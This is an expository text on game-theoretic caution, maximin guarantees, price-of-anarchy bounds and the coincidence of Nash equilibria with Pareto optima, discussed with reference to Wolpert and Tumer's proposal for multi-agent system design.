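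Three economic models illustrate when caution helps. In a model of conflict, each of two agents divides resources R between arms and production, and they share the total production in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each spends half its resources on arms and ends up with 0.5R. A cautious agent prepares for an opponent that spends everything on arms. Its best response is to spend only about 0.41R on arms, because there is little production to fight over. Two cautious agents therefore spend less on arms than they would in equilibrium and get about 0.59R each, although neither intends to restrain the arms race.

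Caution can raise or lower profits when two firms choose how much to produce. Suppose that the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 12 minus the firms' combined output. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If both have a capacity of 6, a cautious firm assumes that its rival will produce 6 and so produces only 3, and both earn 18. If both have a capacity of 10, each assumes that its rival will produce 10, so each produces 1 and earns 10. With a capacity of 12 or more, cautious firms produce nothing. Even where caution raises profits, it does so by raising the price, so a designer who also cares about customers may not want it.

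In the third model, two agents invest in protecting a shared system that is safe if either one's measures work. In equilibrium, they rely on each other and invest too little. A cautious agent assumes that the other will invest nothing, so it invests more. Two cautious agents are both better off than in equilibrium when protection is worth little compared with its cost, but above a certain value they waste money by duplicating each other's work.

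### The minimum-effort game

Caution had a much worse effect in an experiment that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) describe in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students played a game in which each of them repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without being able to communicate. A student's payoff in each round, in dollars, was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

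The lowest effort anyone chooses limits what everyone earns, as in a team whose output depends on its slowest member. If everyone chooses 7, each student earns $1.30. A student who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Choosing 1 pays $0.70 regardless of what the others choose, so $0.70 is the security level.

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because a student who raises their own effort wastes the extra, and one who lowers it makes the whole group worse off. All the students prefer the equilibria with higher effort, so their interests don't conflict as they do in the helping game. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of equilibrium selection selects effort 7.

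But the students' efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly, according to Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. By the tenth round, 72% of the students had reached effort 1, and it was the most common choice in every group. A group of 15 students earns $10.50 a round if everyone plays safe, but it could earn $19.50. The guarantee holds, and the system is weakly trivial if the world utility is the sum of the payoffs, but the group ends up in the worst of the seven equilibria in which everyone chooses the same effort.

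Group size helps to explain this. Suppose each of the others chooses 7 with probability q and 1 otherwise, independently of the rest. With n students, choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 if

1.30qⁿ⁻¹ + 0.10(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) > 0.70, that is, if qⁿ⁻¹ > 1/2.

In a pair, choosing 7 makes sense if the other student is more likely than not to choose it too. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 must choose 7 with a probability above 95%. Crawford notes that most people seem to regard the highest effort as a good bet in small groups but not in large ones. This would be a problem for Wolpert and Tumer, who had large systems in mind.

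The calculation assumes that students care only about their average payoff, so the drift to effort 1 does not prove that they were risk-averse. A student who expects the last round's lowest effort to recur will match it, so one low choice leads the others to lower theirs. Agents may therefore end up with the guaranteed payoff whether or not they sought it. This supports the proposal's prediction about behavior better than its assumption about motives.

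Van Huyck and his colleagues also had some groups play a version in which effort cost nothing. Every effort then guarantees the same $0.80, so aiming high carries no risk. In the first round 84% of the students chose effort 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the cost was restored, the old pattern returned despite this success, and 84% of the students reached effort 1 within five rounds. They had coordinated on high effort because the action that was best for the group was also as safe as any other. A designer who wants to use guarantees should therefore consider which actions carry them. A high guarantee for a single unproductive action may do harm by drawing agents towards it.

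### Between caution and equilibrium play

Maximin play protects an agent against opponents who will do anything to hurt it, while equilibrium play relies entirely on opponents playing their equilibrium strategies. Two proposals are intended as compromises between these approaches.

Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, still considers the worst case but rules out opponents who harm themselves to harm others. Agents consider a nonbinding agreement about what each will do. The agreement's value to an agent is the lowest payoff the agent could get by keeping it, if each of the others either keeps it too or switches to something that would be profitable if nobody else switched. An agreement is an *optimin point* if any other agreement with a higher value for one agent has a lower value for another.

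One of Ismail's examples is a symmetric game with three actions, here labeled D, E and F. The table again gives an agent's own payoff.

| Own action | Other plays D | Other plays E | Other plays F |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| E | 105 | 95 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 210 | 5 |

Every fixed action has a worst case of 0, so an agent can't use worst cases to choose between them. Randomizing can raise the payoff an agent is guaranteed, but not above 5. In the only equilibrium both agents play F, and each also gets 5. Suppose instead that they agree to both play D. Either agent would gain 5 by switching to E, but the other would still get 100. Switching to F would greatly reduce the other agent's payoff, but the agent that switched would lose 95 or more, so the criterion excludes that switch. The agreement is therefore worth 100 to each agent, and it is the only optimin point in fixed actions.

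The guarantee of 100 holds only if the opponent reasons no further than this. If one agent expects the other to switch to E, its best reply is F, which gives it 210 and the other agent 0. The criterion also does not improve the outcome of the helping game. An agreement to help each other has a value of −1 for both agents, because each could profit by breaking it, so the only optimin point is for neither to help.

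In the minimum-effort game, by contrast, the criterion is too optimistic. Nobody can gain by leaving the agreement that everyone chooses 7, so its value is the full $1.30 and it is the only optimin point. Yet large groups of students ended up at the lowest choice. Even without malice, the possibility that one other student was unsure what the rest would do was enough reason to choose a low number.

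In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) lets the agent decide how much to trust the others. In the version for two agents, each agent j has a number εⱼ between 0 and 1. With probability εⱼ it plays whatever is worst for the other agent, and otherwise it plays a best response to the other's strategy. A *safe equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that fit this description. If both numbers are 0, it is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent's number is 0 and the other's is 1, the first agent plays a maximin strategy.

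Ganzfried illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9, while the maximin strategy is always to swerve. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, the expected payoff is −p for swerving and 1 − 11p for going straight, so swerving is better when p exceeds 0.1. A driver that always best-responds can therefore keep the equilibrium strategy if the chance of a hostile opponent is below 10%, but should always swerve if it is higher. The worst-case expected payoff is −1.9 for the equilibrium strategy and −1 for the maximin strategy.

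The change from an equilibrium strategy to a maximin strategy can pass through a third strategy. In a game where a defender protects one of three targets, Ganzfried finds that the defender can use an equilibrium strategy up to a hostility of about 31% and a maximin strategy from about 57%. Between those levels, the solution is neither of these.

This approach fits the students' behavior better than optimin does. With 15 agents in the minimum-effort game, everyone can aim for effort 7 in a safe equilibrium only if the chance that any given opponent is hostile stays below about 5%. With two agents, the limit is 50%. In a large group, then, a little distrust is enough to rule out the best outcome. The approach doesn't fully explain the students' behavior, because everyone choosing effort 1 is also a safe equilibrium at any level of distrust.

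For a designer, safe equilibrium has two drawbacks compared with maximin. First, although Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, finding one requires knowing the other agents' payoffs and is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when the chance of hostility is below 1. Second, with three or more agents, the definition protects only one agent and has the others turn against that agent alone, whereas the 1999 proposal needs guarantees for every agent.

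## How guarantees for agents become a floor for world utility

Suppose that world utility depends only on the agents' utilities, so that G = F(u₁, …, uₙ), and that F never falls when one of them rises. Wolpert and Tumer use this form in their example of a computational market. If each agent i secures at least lᵢ, then

G = F(u₁, …, uₙ) ≥ F(l₁, …, lₙ).

The inequality holds because raising the guaranteed amounts to the actual utilities, one agent at a time, never lowers F. The right-hand side is therefore a floor on world utility, and it makes precise the "some assurances" of the 1999 proposal.

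Weak triviality is almost the same assumption. If two histories give every agent the same utility, each is at least as good for everyone as the other, so a weakly trivial system must give them the same G. World utility is then a function of the agents' utilities, and among combinations that can occur, it never falls when no agent's utility falls. But there may be no history in which every agent gets exactly its guaranteed amount. Weak triviality does not cover that case, so the designer needs a formula for G that does.

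For cautious agents, lᵢ is the guarantee of the action agent i chooses, so an agent lowers the floor if it prefers an action with a lower guarantee but better prospects. At a Nash equilibrium, every agent gets at least its security level vᵢ, so G ≥ F(v₁, …, vₙ) at every equilibrium. The same floor holds if some agents play maximin strategies and the rest play best replies, because a best reply to any actions by the others gives an agent at least its security level. The designer therefore does not have to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, or whether they will reach one.

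### Three measures of world utility

In Harsanyi's game the security levels are 1.5 and 1.6. The table applies three versions of F to the agents' expected utilities.

| World utility | Floor | Best possible | Floor as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the payoffs | 3.1 | 5 | 62% |
| Payoff of the worse-off agent | 1.5 | 2.2 | 68% |
| Product of the payoffs | 2.4 | about 5.04 | 48% |

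The column agent always plays its first action in all three best cases, but the row agent's strategy differs. The sum is highest if the row agent always plays its second action, which gives payoffs of 1 and 4. If the row agent plays its first action with probability 3/5, both agents expect 2.2. The product is highest when that probability is 5/12, and the agents then expect about 1.83 and 2.75.

The floor is not too pessimistic here, since the agents get exactly their security levels both in the equilibrium and when they both play their maximin strategies. The product qualifies as a world utility of this kind only because no payoff in the game is negative. With negative payoffs, raising one agent's payoff could lower the product.

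### Expected utilities and actual outcomes

These floors apply to expected utilities, but a designer may care about the payoffs in a single play. In each of the four outcomes of Harsanyi's game, the worse-off agent gets either 0 or 1, so no single play reaches the floor of 1.5. If both agents play their maximin strategies, one of them gets 0 in 60% of plays. The worse-off agent's payoff then averages only 0.4, and the product of the two payoffs averages 1.5 instead of 2.4. Their sum averages 3.1, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but it is only 2 in 60% of plays.

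To bound the actual value of G, the designer needs guarantees that hold without randomizing. In Harsanyi's game, each agent can guarantee itself 1 this way. If both agents choose the fixed action that does so, the result is (1, 4). No single outcome gives its worse-off agent more than 1, and the total of 5 is the highest possible. That total is partly luck, since the guarantees only ensure a total of at least 2.

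The gap between expected and actual values can grow without limit as systems get larger. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) consider agents who each send traffic over one of m identical links, where an agent's delay equals the total traffic on its link. Suppose there are m agents with one unit of traffic each. An agent that picks a link at random has an expected delay of 1 + (m − 1)/m = 2 − 1/m, however the others behave. No agent's expected delay in an equilibrium can exceed this, because the agent could switch to picking at random.

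The agents are also in equilibrium when they all pick links at random. With three agents and three links, each agent's expected delay is then 1.67, but the expected traffic on the busiest link is 1.89. As the number of agents and links, m, grows, each agent's expected delay stays below 2, while the expected traffic on the busiest link grows in proportion to log m/log log m. Perfect coordination would keep that traffic at 1. A designer who judges the network by its busiest link therefore gets no fixed bound from the agents' individual guarantees.

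The error can also go in the other direction. If the world utility were the payoff of the best-off agent, its average would be at least as high as the floor computed from expected payoffs.

### Larger menus

Wolpert and Tumer want each agent to have a "relatively large set" of guaranteed values to choose from. An agent's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other agents do, so giving it more options can never lower that level, but giving the other agents more options can.

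Both effects occur in Tumer and Wolpert's road example, which has six drivers and two routes between the towns. Without the connecting road, a driver who tosses a coin between the routes has an expected cost of 88.5, no matter how the other five split up. If only that driver may use the connecting road, taking it gives a cost of 81 whatever the others do. But if everyone may use it, the other five might all take it and crowd both of the easily congested stretches. The lowest expected cost a driver can then guarantee is 111, by tossing a coin between the two old routes.

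The drivers' guarantees therefore limit the total cost to 531 without the road and 666 with it. Adding the road raises the equilibrium cost by less, from 498 to 552.

An option that no agent would use can still greatly lower the floor. Suppose the helping game has a third action that lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and the other agent's by 5. Doing nothing is always better for the agent than taking this action, so the equilibrium does not change. But each agent's security level drops from 0 to −5, and the floor for the sum drops from 0 to −10.

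A designer who wants to offer larger menus therefore has to check how each new action could affect the other agents. If the designer guarantees a value for each action and makes up any shortfall, this problem disappears and a larger menu only helps. For example, if the guaranteed values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of them averages 1/2 with one action and 10/11 with ten.

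### When the floor is a fixed share of the optimum

A floor can hold and still be useless. If receiving help in the helping game were worth 300 instead of 3, the optimum would rise from 4 to 598, but the floor would still be 0.

Stating the floor as a share of the optimum also makes sense only if payoffs have a meaningful zero. In the minimum-effort game, playing safe guaranteed each student $0.70 out of a possible $1.30, or 54%. Without the $0.60 that every student received regardless of effort, the guarantee would be $0.10 out of $0.70, or 14%, although the incentives would be the same. Shares make most sense for quantities such as delays or the value of goods, which have a natural zero.

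Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a condition under which every equilibrium achieves a fixed share of the optimum. A game is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λG(s*) − μG(s).

Each term on the left is the payoff that agent i would get if it alone switched from its action in s to its action in s*. Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the best outcome, and suppose that world utility is never less than the sum of the agents' payoffs. Then

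G(s) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(s) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λG(s*) − μG(s).

The second inequality holds because no agent can gain by switching alone, and the third is the smoothness condition. Moving μG(s) to the left gives

G(s) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · G(s*).

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the best possible world utility to the world utility at the worst equilibrium. In a smooth game, this ratio is at most (1 + μ)/λ.

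The proof works for any fallback strategy that agent i can choose without knowing what the others are doing, not only for its part of the best outcome. Suppose each agent's fallback is its maximin strategy and the security levels add up to a share λ of the optimum. The fallback payoffs then add up to at least λG(s*) whatever the others do, so the condition holds with μ = 0 and every equilibrium achieves at least the share λ. This is the floor inequality again, with world utility equal to the sum of the payoffs. In Harsanyi's game λ is 0.62.

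A positive μ makes the condition much easier to meet, because the fallbacks can do badly as long as world utility is already high. The condition still fails in the helping game. When neither agent helps, world utility is 0 and no fallback yields more than 0, so λ cannot be positive.

### Comparing the two bounds on the road

When agents minimize costs, the smoothness condition is Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), where C is the total cost. The total cost of an equilibrium is then at most λ/(1 − μ) times the lowest possible. Roughgarden shows that road networks satisfy the condition with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 if the cost of using each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the number of users. The total cost of an equilibrium in these networks is therefore at most 2.5 times the lowest possible.

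The six drivers' network is of this type. Its equilibrium cost is 1.11 times the optimum, and the drivers' security levels limit it to 666/498, or about 1.34 times. That is a better bound than the factor of 2.5 from smoothness, but the smoothness bound holds for every network of this type, and in some of them the security levels are useless.

Suppose that ten drivers each have their own direct road, whose cost equals its number of users, but each could instead needlessly drive all ten roads. If nine of them do so, the tenth has a cost of 10 even on its direct road. The guarantees therefore limit the total cost only to 100, while the optimum is 10. Smoothness limits it to 25, because the term μC(s) accounts for the very high total cost that the nine drivers would already cause.

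Smoothness does not apply if the world utility is the payoff of the worst-off agent, because the sum of the payoffs usually exceeds that payoff. The floor inequality still applies in this case. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) describes the same limitation for costs. The method fails if the agents' costs add up to less than the system's cost in even one outcome, and it does not give the best possible bound if they always add up to more than the system's cost.

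It may also fail to give good bounds that hold only for some equilibria. When drivers choose among parallel roads with costs of the kind above, equilibria in which each driver picks a fixed road have a total cost of at most 4/3 of the optimum. Roughgarden points out that no smoothness argument can prove this, because a smoothness bound would also cover equilibria in which drivers randomize, and some of those exceed 4/3 of the optimum.

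But this wider coverage is useful for a designer of learning programs. Because the fallbacks do not depend on what the others do, the bound also applies on average to agents with low regret, even if they never settle into an equilibrium. If R is the sum of the agents' regrets per round, the same three steps give

average G ≥ [λG(s*) − R]/(1 + μ).

For no-regret learners R shrinks to zero, and the share returns to λ/(1 + μ).

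### The first-price auction

In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays its own bid, like the one in Tennenholtz's example, every bidder's security level is 0 if bidders can bid any amount. Even so, *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) proves, for the sale of a single item, that no equilibrium has world utility far below its maximum. The winner's payoff is its valuation minus its bid, and the other bidders get 0. World utility is the bidders' payoffs plus the price the seller receives, which equals the winner's valuation, so it is highest when the bidder with the highest valuation wins.

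Consider a bidder with valuation v that switches to bidding v/2, and let p be the highest bid before the switch.

1. If the bidder now wins, its payoff is v/2, which is at least v/2 − p.
2. If it loses, somebody else has bid at least v/2, so v/2 − p is at most 0, and the bidder's payoff is 0.

Either way, the bidder gets at least v/2 − p. In an equilibrium no bidder can gain by switching, so the bidder with the highest valuation, v*, gets at least v*/2 − p. The others get at least 0. Adding the seller's revenue p gives a world utility of at least v*/2, half the optimum. Bidders normally know only their own valuations, so the full proof averages over the possible valuations, but the steps are the same.

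If the seller counts as an agent that receives p, this is a case with μ = 0. The fallback payoffs add up to at least half the optimum, even though no agent's security level is above 0. This is possible because the agents' worst cases cannot happen together. A bidder that offers half its valuation loses only when the seller gets at least that much.

A randomized fallback improves the bound. Suppose the bidder picks its bid b between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with probability density 1/(v − b). The profit from a winning bid, v − b, times this density is 1, so the expected payoff equals the length of the range of winning bids. Against a highest rival bid of p, that is at least (1 − 1/e)v − p. Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum.

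The actual loss comes from differences between bidders. When all valuations come independently from the same distribution, the highest valuation always wins in equilibrium. But if one bidder's valuation is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is uniform between 0 and 2, the weaker bidder faces stiffer competition and bids more aggressively. With a valuation of 0.8, the weaker bidder bids about 0.46 and beats a stronger bidder who has a valuation of 1 but bids about 0.43.

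*An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions* (Hoy, Taggart and Wang, 2018) raised the bound to 74.3% for independent valuations without using smoothness. *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) proved that the exact figure is 1 − 1/e², about 86.5%. For correlated valuations, Roughgarden and colleagues report that 63% is the best possible bound. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) adds that some auctions have no equilibrium, so a bound on equilibria is of no use for them.

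The 63% bound also holds when a seller auctions several items at once and each bidder wants only one. The argument relies on fallbacks that do not depend on the others' bids. If everyone's valuations and bids were known and fixed, a bidder could bid just above the current price of the item it should get for efficiency, and every equilibrium would be fully efficient. A bidder cannot do this if the others randomize. With two bidders and two items, each worth 1 to either bidder, there is an equilibrium in which each bids on one item at random. Half the time they choose the same item, so the expected world utility is 1.5 out of 2.

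### Valid utility games

A similar bound applies to many systems in which agents choose where to work, such as sensors that cover an area or firms that choose locations. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, start from a theorem that Vetta proved in 2002. A *valid utility game* meets three conditions:

1. World utility has diminishing returns. What an agent's action adds to it never grows as the other agents do more.
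2. Each agent's payoff is at least the amount that its action adds to world utility.
3. The payoffs add up to no more than world utility.

If further activity also never lowers world utility, every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimum. Roughgarden derives this by showing that the game is smooth with λ = μ = 1. Suppose each agent in turn switches alone from its action in s to its part of the best outcome s*. The second condition implies that its payoff is at least the world utility its new action adds to the others' actions in s. The first condition implies that this is at least what the new action would add on top of everything in s and the new actions of the agents before it. Summed over all agents, these last additions equal the world utility of s and s* combined minus that of s, which is at least G(s*) − G(s). If every agent gets at least 90% of the payoff from its best reply,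 the guaranteed share falls only from 50% to 47%.

For example, suppose ten agents each choose one of ten targets. A target is worth 1 if anyone covers it, and an agent's payoff is what its choice adds to world utility. The other nine agents may cover all the targets but one, so an agent can guarantee itself an expected payoff of only 1/10, by choosing at random. The security levels add up to 1, a tenth of the optimum, but Vetta's theorem guarantees a world utility of at least 5 in any Nash equilibrium. This bound is higher because the others can make an agent's choice worthless only by covering its target, which raises world utility. In the equilibrium where everyone chooses at random, the agents cover about 6.5 targets on average.

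The crowded bar does not satisfy the conditions, because a night's total value falls when too many people visit. When visitors split that value equally, the equilibrium produces about 3.1 out of a possible 13.2, far less than half.

A designer who can choose the agents' payoffs may be able to do better than half of the best possible total. Suppose target X is worth 1.1 and target Y is worth 1. The first agent can cover either one. The second can cover X or a minor target worth 0.1. If each agent's payoff is what it adds to the total, then in one equilibrium the first covers X and the second covers the minor target, for a total of 1.2. The second agent would add nothing by joining the first at X. If agents at the same target split its value equally, the second agent prefers X whatever the first does, so the first moves to Y and the total is 2.1, the best possible.

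Equal splitting is not always better, though. Paying agents what they add makes the best outcome an equilibrium, which equal splitting may not do. Marden and Roughgarden leave open which of the two has the better worst case in general. For agents who share the same options and split values equally, they prove that

G(best)/G(equilibrium) ≤ 1 + max over k ≤ m ≤ n of [W(k)/W(m) − k/m],

where n is the number of agents and W(k) is the value that k agents produce at a target. The bound covers equilibria in fixed actions and takes the worst target if they differ. If W(k) is proportional to √k, the right-hand side is at most 5/4, so every such equilibrium achieves at least 80% of the optimum. In that case, doubling the number of agents is also enough to match the original optimum.

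All of this assumes that agents can see what the others are doing. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (Grimsman, Brown and Marden, 2022) models agents that each observe only some of the others and act as if the rest were absent. It sorts the agents into information groups, whose members all see one another and the same outsiders. With τ groups, the guaranteed share for equilibria in fixed actions is 1/(1 + τ), which is one half if everyone sees everyone. Four agents have twelve links along which one agent sees another, and removing three can reduce the guarantee to 1/5. With n agents, removing n − 1 links can reduce it to 1/(n + 1).

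The loss is smaller if an agent's payoff from an action never rises when the agent sees more of the others, which holds when agents receive the value they add. In the four-agent example, the guarantee is then at least 1/3. But no choice of payoffs can guarantee more than 1/α, where α is the size of the largest group in which no agent sees another. The members of such a group may all choose the same target even though each could cover a different, equally valuable target that nobody covers.

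## When Nash equilibria and Pareto optima are the same outcomes

The bounds so far only keep world utility from falling too low. Wolpert and Tumer promise more for the extreme case of their proposal, in which every agent has a guarantee of exactly what each of its actions will bring. They claim that the Nash equilibria and the Pareto optimal outcomes are then identical, so that the outcome with the highest world utility is an equilibrium. This is the strongest of three claims that one might make about a game:

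- Some equilibrium is Pareto optimal.
- Every equilibrium is Pareto optimal.
- The equilibria are exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes.

The minimum-effort game satisfies only the weakest of these. The equilibrium in which all the students choose effort 7 is Pareto optimal, but it dominates the other six equilibria, in which they all choose the same lower effort.

An equilibrium can also fail to be Pareto optimal even when no other equilibrium is better for everyone. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) has an example with two equilibria in fixed actions, whose payoffs are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Neither is better for both players, but a third outcome, which is not an equilibrium, gives them (100, 100). The average payoff at (3, 1) is 2% of the highest possible average.

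Wolpert and Tumer's conclusion about world utility depends on every Pareto optimal outcome being an equilibrium. In a weakly trivial system with finitely many outcomes, at least one outcome with the highest world utility is Pareto optimal, so it would also be an equilibrium. Knowing only that every equilibrium is Pareto optimal would not be enough, because the outcome with the highest world utility might be Pareto optimal without being an equilibrium.

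### Payoffs that depend only on the agent's own action

If an agent has an exact guarantee for each of its actions, the other agents cannot affect its payoff. Its utility can then be written as uᵢ(a) = fᵢ(aᵢ), where aᵢ is its own action. Let Mᵢ be the highest value of fᵢ. The proof that the two sets coincide is short:

1. An outcome is an equilibrium exactly when every agent gets Mᵢ. An agent that gets less can gain by switching to its best action, and one that gets Mᵢ cannot gain at all.
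2. An outcome in which every agent gets Mᵢ is Pareto optimal, because no other outcome gives any agent more.
3. An outcome in which some agent gets less than Mᵢ is not Pareto optimal. That agent could switch to its best action, which would raise its own payoff and leave all the others unchanged.

An equilibrium gives every agent at least as much as any other outcome does, so by weak triviality its world utility is also at least as high. This result is stronger than the one Wolpert and Tumer state, because it means that every equilibrium has the highest possible world utility. It also holds when agents randomize, because an agent in equilibrium randomizes only among actions that give it Mᵢ.

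Whether agents are cautious also no longer matters. An agent reaches its security level, Mᵢ, by choosing its best action, as an equilibrium player would. The floor on world utility implied by the security levels equals its highest possible value.

However, the assumption removes the designer's original problem. Drivers on the freeway cause congestion because each of them slows the others down, and in the extreme case no driver can slow another. Wolpert and Tumer point to general equilibrium theory, in which traders take market prices as given, as an example of this kind of setting. In most systems the agents do affect each other, and it is unclear how much of the result still holds when they do.

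### When agents affect each other

The helping game can show this if the benefit b varies while the cost of helping stays at 1. Agent i's payoff is −xᵢ + bxⱼ, where xᵢ is 1 if it helps and 0 if it does not, and xⱼ is the same for the other agent. Never helping is the only equilibrium at any b, since an agent's own help always costs it 1. But the Pareto optimal outcomes change:

| Benefit b | Pareto optimal outcomes in fixed actions |
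|---|---|
| 0 | neither helps |
| between 0 and 1 | neither helps, or only one helps |
| exactly 1 | all four outcomes |
| above 1 | both help, or only one helps |

At b = 0 each payoff depends only on the agent's own action, and the equilibrium is the only Pareto optimal outcome.

With a small positive b, the equilibrium is still Pareto optimal, but it is no longer the only Pareto optimal outcome. If b is 0.5 and only the first agent helps, the payoffs are (−1, 0.5). This outcome is also Pareto optimal, because no other outcome gives the second agent as much. The equilibrium is better for a designer who adds up the payoffs, since its sum is 0 rather than −0.5. But if the designer counts the second agent's payoff three times, the outcome where only the first agent helps is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the equilibrium is still worth 0. The best outcome for the system is then not an equilibrium,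 even though the system is weakly trivial.

Above b = 1, the equilibrium is Pareto dominated, as it was at b = 3. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* (2021) describes the Pareto optimal outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma when agents may randomize. In the helping game, these are the outcomes in which at least one agent is certain to help. The equilibrium is far from this set, since neither agent ever helps.

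The threshold falls quickly as the number of agents grows. Suppose that each of n agents can help all the others at once, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises each of theirs by b. If k agents help, the payoffs add up to k[(n − 1)b − c]. When (n − 1)b is below c, this total is negative for any k above 0, so somebody must be worse off than in the equilibrium, where nobody helps and everyone gets 0. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto optimal. When (n − 1)b is above c, all the agents would be better off if they all helped.

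With c = 1 and b = 0.01, the threshold is at 101 agents. Each agent's payoff is almost independent of any other single agent, who can change it by at most 0.01. Yet in a system of 1,001 agents, each misses out on a payoff of 9 because nobody helps. An approximate guarantee must therefore limit the combined effect of all the other agents, not just the effect of each one.

### Who pays for a full guarantee

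A designer could try to create the extreme case, where each agent's payoff depends only on its own action, by compensating agents for what the others do. In the helping game with b = 3, each agent would receive 3 whenever the other doesn't help, so it would get the value of being helped either way. The result depends on who provides the compensation.

| | An outsider pays | The agent that withholds help pays |
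|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff if it helps | 2 | 2 |
| Agent's payoff if it does not help | 3 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | neither helps | both help |
| Sum of the agents' payoffs | 6 | 4 |
| Outsider's payoff | −6 | 0 |
| Total for everyone | 0 | 4 |

If an outsider pays for the guarantee, both agents withhold their help and get 3 each. For the two agents, this is the only Pareto optimal outcome and has the highest sum of payoffs, as the proof requires. But the outsider loses 6, so the total for all three parties is 0, as it was without the guarantee. If the outsider counts as a third agent, all four outcomes are Pareto optimal, because the agents can reduce its loss only at their own expense. The equilibrium has the lowest three-party total of the four. A designer who pays for guarantees from outside the system should therefore include their cost in the world utility.

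If an agent that withholds help has to compensate the other, both agents help. Each agent receives 3 whatever it does, either as help or as compensation. Withholding help costs it 3 in compensation and leaves it with 0, while helping costs 1 and leaves it with 2. In general, an agent earns b − c by helping and 0 by not helping, so it helps exactly when its help is worth more than it costs. The equilibrium therefore has the highest sum of payoffs at any b and c. The payments cancel out within the system, so nobody outside it bears a loss.

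The payoffs would be the same if the recipient of help had to pay 3 for it. Each agent must bear the full effect of its own action on the other, so somebody has to observe who helped, know what the help was worth and be able to enforce the payments. The outsider's compensation depends only on what the other agent did, so it gives an agent no reason to help.

Demeze-Jouatsa, Pongou and Tondji (2021), in *A Free and Fair Economy*, prove a related result for agents who produce something together and share the surplus by four rules: pay does not depend on who an agent is, the agents receive the whole surplus, an agent that adds nothing gets nothing, and a more productive agent doesn't earn less. The only way of sharing the surplus that follows all four rules is a generalization of the Shapley value, which pays an agent an average of what it adds when it joins different groups of the others. Under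 this scheme, an equilibrium in fixed actions always exists. If the technology is strictly monotonic, meaning roughly that more input always produces more surplus, the equilibrium is also unique and Pareto optimal.

In the helping game, each act of help adds a surplus of 3 − 1 = 2, and these rules give that amount to the agent that helped. The payoffs are the same as under rules that penalize agents for withholding help.

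Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues' result also holds when part of the surplus is taxed and shared equally, which gives unproductive agents a basic income.

If half of the surplus in the helping game goes into such a fund, an agent gets 1.5 for its own help and 0.5 for the other's. Its payoff now depends on what the other does, but both agents still help, and that is still the only Pareto optimal outcome. So an exact guarantee is sufficient for the Nash equilibria and Pareto optima to coincide, but not necessary. But the surplus must be net of the cost of helping, because if agents bore that cost alone, a high tax could make helping unprofitable in a large group.

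### A guarantee for only one action

A guarantee for a single action can make every equilibrium Pareto optimal. Suppose ten travelers can each take a train, which always takes 55 minutes, or drive, which takes 20 + 10x minutes if x of them drive. In equilibrium, three of them drive, which takes 50 minutes. A fourth driver would need 60 minutes, which is longer than the train takes.

No other outcome would make some of the ten better off without making any of them worse off. The three drivers would have to keep driving, because the train is slower. Anyone who joined them would take at least 60 minutes, which is longer than the train takes. The same argument applies whenever one action has a fixed payoff and the other becomes less attractive as more agents choose it.

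The sets still differ. It is also Pareto optimal for only one or two travelers to drive, because another driver would slow them down. With two drivers, the travelers save 30 minutes in total compared with all taking the train, but with three they save only 15.

The result can fail when best responses are tied. If the train took 50 minutes, three drivers would still be in equilibrium, but one of them could take the train at no loss and save the other two 10 minutes each. *Pay or Play* (2013) proves a general result of this kind for a class of games in which each agent chooses between two such actions. If best responses are unique, every equilibrium in fixed actions is Pareto optimal compared with all other combinations of fixed actions. With ties, some games in the class have equilibria in fixed actions, but none of them is Pareto optimal.

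### Making the sets coincide on paper

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show that changing payoffs can make the Nash equilibria and Pareto optima coincide without affecting anyone's incentives. They split any finite game into three parts: a *potential* part that captures the agents' common interests, a *harmonic* part that captures their conflicts, and a *nonstrategic* part made up of amounts that an agent receives regardless of its own action. Changing the nonstrategic part produces a strategically equivalent game, with the same equilibria but possibly different Pareto optima.

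The change that makes the sets coincide is to subtract from each agent's payoff the most it could have obtained against the others' actions:

ũᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) − max over a′ᵢ of uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

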